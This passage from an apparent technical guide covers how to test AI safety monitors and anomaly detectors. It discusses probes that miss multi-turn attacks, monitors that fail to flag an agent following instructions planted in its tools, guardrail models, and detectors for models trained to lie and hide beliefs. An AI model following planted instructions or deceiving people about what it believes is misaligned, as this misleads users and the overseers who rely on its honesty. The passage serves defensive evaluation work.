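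The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Only 41 of the probe's training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may explain part of the gap. The probe also flagged 11.5% of the look-alike conversations, but that figure is imprecise because it apparently represents seven conversations out of only 61. The set's size is inferred from its published rates, which are all multiples of 1/61.

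A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for a harmless conversation with *n* independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of *p*. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Real checks are rarely independent, because an odd conversation tends to look odd at every turn. Depending on how closely the checks agree, the rate after ten could range from 5% to 50%, so the tester has to measure it by counting conversations with at least one false alarm.

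A monitor's threshold needs testing too. Gao tested monitors on an AI agent that received planted instructions through its tools, with ten attempts at each case. One monitor ranked the individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But when Gao set its threshold so that false alarms would affect at most 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Gao had required at least 40 such cases for a firm conclusion, so the exact detection rate is uncertain, but the monitor clearly wasn't useful at that threshold despite its good AUROC.

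### Checking that a rewritten request is still harmful

For their last test set, Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite known harmful requests. Rewriting can remove the harm, much as an image generator can turn an image of a 5 into one of a 1, so they could not assume the old labels still applied.

Their check looks at the reply as well as the request:

1. Give the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training and keep the reply as a baseline.
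2. Give the rewritten request to the model under test.
3. Have an automated rater, itself a language model, compare the two replies.
4. Count the attack as successful only if the monitor raised no alarm and the new reply is at least as harmful as the baseline.

The baseline comes from the original request, so a rewrite that has lost its harmful purpose should fail at step 4. The check works well for measuring successful attacks on the whole system, but less well for labelling prompts, because a model may refuse a request that is still harmful. A tester who needs a label for every prompt should have people read the prompts the model refused and a sample of the rater's other decisions.

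Scoring also needs a rule for missing replies. An early version of the scoring counted a missing reply as a success for the attacker, and an automated search for better test prompts began producing inputs that crashed the server. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing reply as a failed attack.

### Holding out whole datasets

Testers often build a large test by merging public datasets. If some of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and others only harmless ones, a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether the prompt is harmful.

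If the harmless training examples are all business emails and the harmful ones are all chat messages, a classifier could learn to flag anything that isn't an email.

| Test inputs | Flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless emails, same source as training | 0 | 100 |
| 100 harmful chat messages, same source as training | 100 | 100 |
| 100 harmless chat messages, new source | 100 | 0 |
| 100 harmful emails, new source | 0 | 0 |

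Its accuracy is 100% on the familiar sources and 0% on the new ones. Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal this, because it shuffles all the examples, divides them into, say, five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every source therefore appears in both the training and the test data.

Fomin instead used leave-one-dataset-out testing on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total:

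1. Merge any datasets that are too alike to count as separate. Fomin merged two that used identical instructions for guarding a password, which left 17.
2. Set one whole dataset aside.
3. Train the classifier on all the others.
4. Test it on the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 with whole datasets held out. On three other models, cross-validation gave an AUROC of at least 0.998 each time, but with whole datasets held out it ranged from 0.829 to 0.920.

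The drop varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Half malicious | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | All malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron | All harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% malicious | 97.9% | 96.7% |

With the Enron emails held out, the probe raised false alarms on 17.4% of ordinary business emails. That rate would be more useful than the average to a company planning to screen email.

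Calculating an AUC requires both harmful and harmless examples, but 11 of the 17 datasets have only one kind, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds. Each round has its own classifier, and if one gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. Part of the drop may come from these score differences. They would still matter in use, because a deployed monitor applies the same threshold to all sources.

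There is good evidence that classifiers could exploit a dataset's style. Another classifier that Fomin trained on the model's activations identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. It is less clear whether style causes the drop. Removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. A held-out dataset may also contain a new kind of attack, which would be harder to detect in any style. Datasets with only harmful or only harmless prompts can't fully explain the drop, because it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both.

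Definitions of harm can also differ between datasets. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found that existing datasets cover only parts of the subject and divide it into inconsistent categories. They built a dataset of 32,460 samples with human labels in 15 categories of harm. A tester who merges datasets should relabel at least a sample of each under one written policy. Otherwise, a monitor may appear to fail on a held-out dataset only because that dataset defines harm differently.

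### Ten guardrail models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

The model's accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on the 145 new ones. Young reports the 57.2-point fall but gives the starting point as 85.3%, which would make the fall 51.5 points. The 85.3% is the model's accuracy on all 1,445 prompts, including the new ones: (1,300 × 91.0% + 145 × 33.8%) / 1,445 = 85.3%.

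The subset sizes also need checking, because the prompts in Young's list of sources add up to 1,545, which is 100 too many. The sizes in the error analysis add up to the correct total of 1,445, with 800 attacks and 500 harmless prompts in the public set, and 135 attacks and 10 harmless prompts in the new one. Harmless prompts therefore make up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new set.

This difference matters because passing harmless prompts raises a permissive model's accuracy. Young's overall rates for harmful and harmless prompts give a rough count of the attacks each model detected. The ranges below allow for any number of correct answers on the ten new harmless prompts.

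| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks detected, public | Attacks detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard detected far fewer of the new attacks. LlamaGuard, from Meta, detected about the same share of attacks in both sets. Its measured accuracy fell by half mainly because the new set had fewer harmless prompts for it to let through.

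Qwen3Guard's fall may be due to its developers training it on the public prompts or very similar ones, or to Young designing the new prompts to be difficult. A tester could separate the two explanations by adding new prompts that are as direct as the public ones. If the model catches those, the difficulty of the others is the more likely cause. If it misses them too, it has probably overfitted to the public collections.

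Two of the ten models answered the prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Testers should record these answers as a separate outcome and decide in advance what the system will do when it receives no verdict. If the system lets the prompt through, a harmful prompt with no verdict counts as a miss.

### Why deception is hard to label

People can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, but deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of it to test a detector.

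Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may have learned that whining opens the door without having any idea what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably following a learned rule, and the same may be true of models with planted triggers. To investigate, a tester can change what the other party seems to know and see whether the model changes its behaviour to match.

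Role-play can also make it doubtful that a response labelled dishonest is a real lie. One prompt in a public honesty benchmark casts the model as an agent who guards a secret facility and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which the benchmark would label dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and calm face, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often named an AI safety researcher.

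A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and it then identified itself as Qwen. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the invented roles in the honesty benchmark. They conclude that the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the answer was honest. A tester might still label the answer a lie, since Gemini normally gives its real name.

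Testers can avoid part of the problem by labelling lies instead of strategic deception. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses replies from the Liars' Bench dataset and counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This rule is easy to apply and excludes simple ignorance, but it doesn't exclude role-play or a changed belief. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors that learn one kind of lie often miss others, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

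A model's written reasoning can provide clearer labels, because it sometimes includes a plan to deceive. But a tester who relies on it will label deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. The test then can't show whether a monitor detects deception or only text about deception.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to get more reliable labels by training 13 models to hide something and checking that each held the belief it denied. One of the models acts as if the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word forms and explains in its reasoning that it chose them because of the user's sex. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's sex. The translation is useful evidence that the model holds the belief, because it shows the belief affecting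 more than the denial.

The test also includes control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age or hair colour. The model can honestly answer no to these, so its replies resemble the lies but are true.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that use activations or the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. Their scores were 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Testing only on instructed lies would have greatly overstated how well these detectors handle lies that come from training.

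They also found a mistake in the threshold-setting code released for an earlier probe. The reported detection rate was at least 96% with false alarms on 1% of honest replies, but it fell to 73.2% once they corrected the code. Developers who publish the individual scores as well as the final rates make such mistakes easier to find.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the monitored model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Any test with verified lies has some form of this problem, because it can't include lies that nobody yet knows how to detect.

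## Scoring the monitor and sizing the test

After a test, the tester has a score, an alarm decision and a label for every case, and must reduce these to a few figures for choosing a monitor or deciding whether to deploy it. The size of the test limits what the figures can show. For example, a monitor that catches all of 30 injected faults could still miss nearly one in ten faults of the same kind.

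### What each measure hides

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case that calls for an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. To calculate it, the tester compares every such pair, counting ties as half. In the traffic-sign example at the start, the four wrong readings scored 0.92, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.31, and the six correct ones scored 0.68, 0.47, 0.36, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08. The wrong reading has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

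Calculating AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors early on. For the same reason, two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, simulated two factory inspection problems and calculated the best possible detector for each. Both detectors had an AUROC of 99%. With false alarms on 1% of good products, one missed 7.4% of faulty products and the other missed 15%.

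The miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to what an operator needs. The tester sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed, then counts the faults that score below it. The result holds only for that false-alarm rate, as the food-sorting results for GRAM showed. The miss rate is also less stable than AUROC. With 200 ordinary inputs, the two highest scores determine where the 1% threshold falls. Wheat and colleagues found that miss rates changed much more than AUROC between validation and test data.

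Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the detection rate. A monitor that raises only one alarm has perfect precision if that alarm is correct, however many faults it misses, and a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. F1 combines the two measures as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. F1 doesn't show which of the two is low, because 90% precision with 50% recall gives the same score, 0.64, as 50% precision with 90% recall.

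### Precision when faults are rare

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs. On a balanced test with 10,000 of each, it detects 9,500 faults and raises 100 false alarms, so its precision is 99%. The table shows the same monitor's results on a million inputs as faults become rarer.

| Faults per million | Detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
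| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good at telling faults from ordinary inputs in every row, and its AUROC would be the same throughout. With prevalence π, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Testers should therefore report *d* and *f* and use this formula to calculate precision at the prevalence they expect in production. The result is an estimate, because *d* depends on the mix of faults. With 100 faults per million, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.0095% for half of the alarms to be correct.

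Accuracy is even less useful here. The monitor in the last row classifies 99.0% of inputs correctly, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly.

Whether 0.9% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm makes a car brake hard, 9,999 unnecessary stops would rule the monitor out. But if each alarm sends a product to a second inspection, the inspectors find one fault in every 106 products they check, instead of one in every 10,000. When inspectors have time for only *K* checks, the tester can calculate the precision among the *K* highest-scoring inputs, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*.

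### Fixing the threshold before the test

A threshold chosen after seeing the test data is fitted to chance features of that data. Suppose a tester runs 100 ordinary inputs and then sets the threshold just above their highest score. This guarantees a measured false-alarm rate of zero. If later inputs come from the same source, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring above all 100, because each of the 101 is equally likely to be the highest. Over a million inputs, that averages about 9,900 false alarms.

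Many published F1 scores are flawed because researchers try every threshold on the test data and report the best result. Yang and colleagues describe such a score as an upper limit that assumes perfect tuning.

Choosing the best of several monitors causes the same problem. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data and then tested it on new data. With 1,000 training examples, about five of them faulty, their range for the change in AUROC runs from a fall of 47.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.6. With 10,000 examples and about 50 faults, it runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 1.3.

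The team has to use the tuning cases to settle the monitor and its threshold before anyone looks at the final set. If the monitor adjusts its own threshold in use, the team has to settle the rule for adjusting it too. If the team changes the threshold after seeing the final results, the final set has become tuning data, and the tester needs a new final set.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

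Guerin and colleagues define three measures of what the monitor does for the whole system. Each input gets a safety return, which is high if what follows is safe, and a mission return, which is high if the system gets on with its job. The measures compare the average returns of the model alone, the model with its monitor, and a perfect model:

- Safety Gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return of the model alone.
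- Residual Hazard is the safety return of a perfect model minus the safety return with the monitor.
- Availability Cost is the mission return of the model alone minus the mission return with the monitor.

In the simplest version for a classifier, the safety return is 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct output, and 1 otherwise.

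Suppose the model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs. The monitor catches 80 of them and also rejects 90 of the 900 correct outputs.

| | Model alone | With monitor | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety return | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average mission return | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The Safety Gain is 0.08, the Residual Hazard is 0.02 and the Availability Cost is 0.09. The first two always add up to the hazard of the model alone, which is 0.10 here. Dividing each of them by 0.10, the share of inputs the model gets wrong, gives a detection rate of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. Dividing the Availability Cost by 0.90, the share the model gets right, gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

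A positive Safety Gain doesn't prove that a monitor performs better than chance. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on small photographs with altered lighting and measured a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. These figures mean that the monitor caught 23% of the model's errors and rejected 23% of its correct outputs. Rejecting 23% of the photographs at random would have done equally well.

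In this simple version, the three measures are the familiar rates in another form. They become more informative when the returns reflect real consequences. Suppose 90 of the 100 errors are mild, with a hazard of 0.1 each, and ten are severe, with a hazard of 1 each, for a total hazard of 19. If the monitor catches 78 mild errors and two severe ones, its detection rate is still 80%, but it removes only 9.8 of the 19. The Safety Gain is 0.0098 and the Residual Hazard is 0.0092.

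Alarms can be hazardous too. If each of the 90 unnecessary alarms causes a sudden stop with a hazard of 0.1, they add 9 to the total, and the Safety Gain falls to 0.0008, which is almost no improvement in safety. The weights of 0.1 and 1 are judgements, so the tester should publish them and check whether other reasonable values would reverse the conclusion.

All three measures also depend on how often the model is wrong in the test. With the simple returns and the same detection and false-alarm rates, a model that was wrong once in 1,000 inputs would give a Safety Gain of 0.0008 and an Availability Cost of about 0.1.

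### How many injections without a miss

If a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To show that the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough injections that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% would catch them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The smallest whole number that works is 299. Worse monitors would be even less likely to get through.

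| Miss rate to rule out | Injections needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/*n*.

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this calculation to determine what a clean result can establish about harmful outputs from language models. This section applies the same argument to monitors, with missed detections in place of harmful outputs. The mathematics carries over because each trial either produces the event or doesn't.

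The 95% is not the probability that the miss rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how good the monitor seemed before the test. Kaur instead asks how strongly a clean result favours one possible miss rate over another. A monitor that misses 0.5% of faults is about 4.5 times as likely to catch 299 in a row as one that misses 1%. Raising that ratio to ten would take 458 injections.

Showing that one monitor is better than another takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials per system. Running both monitors on the same injections usually reduces that number.

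A test can allow for misses and still show that the monitor's miss rate is below 1%, but it has to be larger: 473 injections with at most one miss, or 628 with at most two. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 injections with no misses allowed, but would extend the test to 473 after one miss. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%.

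The same formula applies to false alarms. In the earlier example with 100 faults per million, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate were at most 0.0095%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 31,500 independent ordinary inputs without a false alarm. Ordinary inputs are usually easy to collect, so a test may reasonably contain a hundred times as many of them as faults.

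A monitor may also catch every injection because the test was too easy. Kaur recommends a positive control, which in a test for harmful outputs is a model known to be able to produce them. For a monitor, the tester could run the same injections on a deliberately weakened version, perhaps one with its threshold set far too high. If the weakened version also catches them all, the result gives no reason to prefer the real monitor.

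The value of a test depends on how much more often it finds a miss in bad monitors than in acceptable ones. Suppose it finds a miss in 90% of bad monitors and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable monitor as from a bad one. If the test instead finds a miss in 85% of acceptable monitors, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. An adversarial search that makes a hundred attempts counts as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last. To get a second trial, the tester has to restart the search from scratch.

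### Why variants of one fault are not separate trials

Suppose a tester injects 300 faults, 30 variants of each of ten types, and the monitor catches them all. If the monitor catches one type of blur at one severity, it will probably catch the other 29 variants, so they add little new evidence.

The design effect gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. With *k* variants of each type and a correlation of ρ between the results for two variants of the same type,

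effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

| Correlation within a type | Effective trials out of 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 |

Kaur warns against using the effective number in an exact formula such as the zero-failure bound, because that number is an approximation. The last row is an exception, since the monitor there either catches or misses every example of a type, so the test has only ten independent trials. Ten successes rule out a miss rate above 26%, while 300 successes in independent trials would rule out one above about 1%.

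What counts as an independent trial depends on the claim. If the tester wants to know the miss rate for one kind of sensor noise, 299 photographs drawn at random, each with fresh noise, are independent trials. They provide almost no evidence about fog or dead pixels. To support a claim about faults in general, the tester needs many types of fault, drawn from the range that the claim covers.

Reports often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports a harmful response in four of 328 cases. Each case was a prompt that the model had answered five times. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to a harmful response, but not how many responses are harmful. Similarly, if a monitor is tested on five noisy versions of each photograph, the report needs to state whether it counts photographs or versions.

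When the monitor has missed some faults, the tester can measure the uncertainty by resampling whole types:

1. Group the results by fault type.
2. Draw ten types at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, and take all the variants of each.
3. Calculate the detection rate for this new collection.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

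If the monitor catches every variant of nine types and none of the tenth, its detection rate is 90%. Treating the 300 injections as independent gives a range of about 87% to 93%. Resampling by type gives a range of 70% to 100%, because the failed type sometimes doesn't appear in a resample and sometimes appears three times.

Resampling by type gives only a rough range when there are as few as ten types. If the monitor missed nothing, every new collection also has a detection rate of 100%, so the range shrinks to a single point. The tester should then go back to the zero-failure bound and count types instead of variants. If the same photographs appear under every fault type, the results are also linked by photograph, so the tester should repeat the resampling by photograph and report the wider of the two ranges.

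### Scoring alarms over time

A fault in a sensor stream may last for hundreds of readings, but it counts as one trial for the zero-failure bound. Scoring the alarms is harder, because a monitor that flags three out of a hundred faulty readings may do all that an operator needs.

Researchers have often used point adjustment, which counts every reading in a fault as detected if the monitor flagged at least one of them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that random alarms can score extremely well under this rule.

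Suppose 1,000 readings contain one fault that lasts for 100 readings. A useless monitor flags each reading with a probability of 2%, regardless of its value. Typically, it flags two readings during the fault and 18 outside it. If each reading is scored separately, the monitor's precision is 2/20, or 10%, and its detection rate is 2%. Point adjustment counts all 100 fault readings as detected but leaves the 18 false alarms unchanged. Precision becomes 100/118, or 85%, the detection rate becomes 100%, and F1 rises from 0.03 to 0.92.

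The trick works because faults last for many readings. If each reading has a 2% chance of a random alarm, the chance that at least one alarm falls within a fault of *L* readings is 1 − 0.98ᴸ, which is 10% for five readings and 87% for 100. Kim and colleagues report that faults in the usual public datasets last for roughly 100 to 5,000 readings.

Two other rules also let a monitor miss some readings during a fault. Kim and colleagues propose PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the monitor flagged more than *K*% of the fault's readings. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score when one warning per fault is enough. This score counts detections by fault but calculates precision from individual readings. The table compares the random monitor with a useful one that flags 60 readings during the fault and five outside it.

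| Scoring rule | F1, random monitor | F1, useful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Point adjustment | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| PA%K with *K* = 20 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Composite F-score | 0.18 | 0.96 |

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change in the alarms. Yang and colleagues compared four real detectors with random ones on artificial and real data. The average point-adjusted F1 was 0.84 for the real detectors and 0.43 for the random ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds, separated them much better, at 0.71 for the real detectors and 0.06 for the random ones.

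Other measures give partial credit for alarms just before or after a fault, because people often disagree about when a fault began. VUS-PR, for example, averages the area under the precision-recall curve over a range of tolerances. Wide tolerances also raise the scores of random alarms. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that random anomaly scores averaged 0.03 with no tolerance and 0.16 with tolerances of up to 128 readings. Their own version, which adjusts the tolerance to each detection, gave them 0.04. A tester who injects the faults knows exactly when they start and end, so a narrow tolerance is usually enough, but it should allow for any delay built into the monitor, such as the lag from averaging over the last ten readings.

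Even a sound measure can mislead if someone runs a monitor many times and reports only the best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with random scores on 250 series, each containing one fault. The table shows how often the random scores reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. Affiliation F1 gives credit for closeness in time.

| Measure | One random run | Best of 41 random runs |
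|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| PA%K with *K* = 50 | 2% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |

A slowly drifting random score will sometimes be high by chance during the only fault in a series, which gives it an excellent AUROC. Its precision is usually still poor, because it is also high during many ordinary readings. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, or PA%K, and asks researchers to state how many runs they made. Random scores can still sometimes do well on such measures. On another public dataset, the best of 41 random runs reached the 90% mark under VUS-PR on a quarter of the series.

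The composite F-score or PA%K is a reasonable choice for a monitor that will go into service, together with the share of faults it catches in time for the response to work. The tester should also apply the same scoring to a random monitor with the same overall alarm rate. Kim and colleagues suggest an untrained neural network as a second baseline, because its errors grow with the size of the readings and it can therefore detect large spikes.

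False alarms also need to be counted in a sensible unit. An operator may need to check only once after three false alarms in a row, but has to check three times if they are spread over a day. Yang and colleagues describe one measure that divides the series into short windows and counts at most one false alarm in each. With 12 readings and windows of three, three false alarms count as one if they fall in the same window and as three if they fall in different windows. An operator will probably find the number of separate false-alarm episodes per day easier to use than a percentage of readings.

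## How test sets differ from production

A detection rate describes the faults in one test set. The same monitor may catch far fewer faults in production, for several separate reasons.

| Difference | Example for a traffic-sign monitor | Effect in production |
|---|---|---|
| Another mix of faults | Branches hide signs more often than sensors fail | The detection rate moves towards the rate for the commonest faults |
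| Subtler faults | The lens mists over slightly, not completely | The detection rate usually falls |
| Traces left by injection | The tester's program compresses only the altered images | Real faults lack the trace, so the detection rate falls |
| Faults nobody imagined | A new electronic sign flickers on camera | Unknown until it happens |
| Changing normal behaviour | A city replaces its signs with brighter ones | False alarms rise |
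| Attackers who adapt | Someone tries sticker after sticker until no alarm comes | The detection rate falls over time |

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't remove any of these differences. But testing at several severities shows how quickly detection falls as faults get subtler, and passing clean data through the injection program exposes many of the traces that the program leaves in the data.

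A test can miss changes in normal behaviour because its clean data often comes from the same period as the training data. The temperature monitor in the earlier worked example, which raises an alarm above 28.9 degrees, would flag every summer afternoon that reached 30, even though the thermometer was working. What counts as normal can also change when somebody uses the same data for a new purpose. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that the same event may be an anomaly in one application and normal in another. For example, the temperature of a warm night may be normal in data used to forecast demand, but it would be an emergency inside a cold store.

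### Another mix of faults

A team might test its traffic-sign monitor on equal numbers of four kinds of fault, even though some kinds are more common than others on the road.

| Fault | Detection rate | Share in the test | Share in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out image | 99% | 25% | 5% |
| Heavy sensor noise | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| Thick fog | 90% | 25% | 15% |
| Sign half hidden by a branch | 40% | 25% | 70% |
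| **Overall detection rate** | | **81%** | **56%** |

Each overall detection rate is the sum, across all kinds of fault, of each kind's share of faults times its detection rate. For production, that is 0.05 × 99% + 0.10 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.70 × 40% = 56%. The monitor detects each kind of fault at the same rate as in the test, but it misses 44% of all faults in production, compared with 19% in the test.

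Improving detection of half-hidden signs would help more than improving detection of the other faults. Raising it from 40% to 60% would bring the production figure from 56% to 70%, while perfect detection of the first three faults would bring it only to 58%. An attacker who knew the current detection rates would partly cover signs, and the monitor would catch at most 40% of such attacks.

Teams usually estimate each kind of fault's share in production from incident records, which can mislead them if they learn about faults mainly from the monitor's alarms. Of 1,000 faults in the example, 700 are half-hidden signs, but they cause only 280 of the 560 or so alarms. A team that counted alarms would put their share at 50% and calculate an overall detection rate of 67%. The team can correct this by dividing each count by the detection rate for that kind of fault, which for half-hidden signs gives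 280 / 0.40 = 700. The correction works only if the test's rates hold in production, and it can't recover a kind of fault that never causes an alarm.

Some production faults will belong to none of the tested kinds. If their share is *u* and the monitor detects a share *d* of the rest, the overall detection rate could be anywhere from (1 − *u*)*d*, if the monitor misses all the untested faults, to (1 − *u*)*d* + *u*, if it catches them all. With *d* = 56%:

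| Share of untested faults | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 56% |
| 10% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 45% | 65% |
| 40% | 34% | 74% |

The range is as wide as the untested share, so more injections of the four tested kinds can't narrow it. If the team knows only that the untested share is between 0% and 40%, it has to allow for the whole range from 34% to 74%.

Injecting more types of fault helps, but nobody can tell when the list is complete. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026) uses nine types of artificial anomaly and acknowledges that success on them does not prove a method can detect all real failures. Wheat and colleagues similarly note that making a defect on purpose in a factory requires already knowing which defect to look for.

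### Planting faults to estimate how many remain

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began planting known bugs in programs to estimate how many unknown ones were left. They called this technique error seeding or bebugging. The idea came from an American air-defence system that used a similar one to keep its radar operators alert.

Suppose engineers plant 100 faults and their tests find 80 of them. The same tests also find 40 native faults, which nobody planted. If the tests find native faults as easily as planted ones, those 40 are 80% of all native faults. The estimated total is therefore 40 / 0.80 = 50 native faults, ten of which are still undetected.

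*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of teaching notes from Simon Fraser University, says this estimate assumes that the planted faults represent the actual ones. If tests find 80% of the planted faults and 40 native faults, the estimated number of native faults is 40 / 0.80 = 50, with 10 still hidden. But if native faults are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the tests catch 40% of them. The estimate then becomes 40 / 0.40 = 100, with 60 still hidden, six times as many as before.

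If a monitor catches 80% of injected faults and 40 confirmed real ones, its owner might conclude that it has missed ten real faults. That estimate assumes the monitor catches real faults at the same rate as injected ones. If it catches only 40% of real faults, it has missed 60, and the owner can't tell from the injection test which figure is closer.

Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compare seeding with two designs that use only native faults. One removes each fault when testers find it, and the other marks it so that they can recognise it again. Suppose one round of testing finds and marks 30 faults, and a second, independent round finds 24, of which 18 are already marked. The second round found 60% of the marked faults, so its 24 faults are probably about 60% of the total, which gives 40. Even with real faults, the estimate will be too low if some are much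 easier to find than others, because both rounds will tend to find the easy ones.

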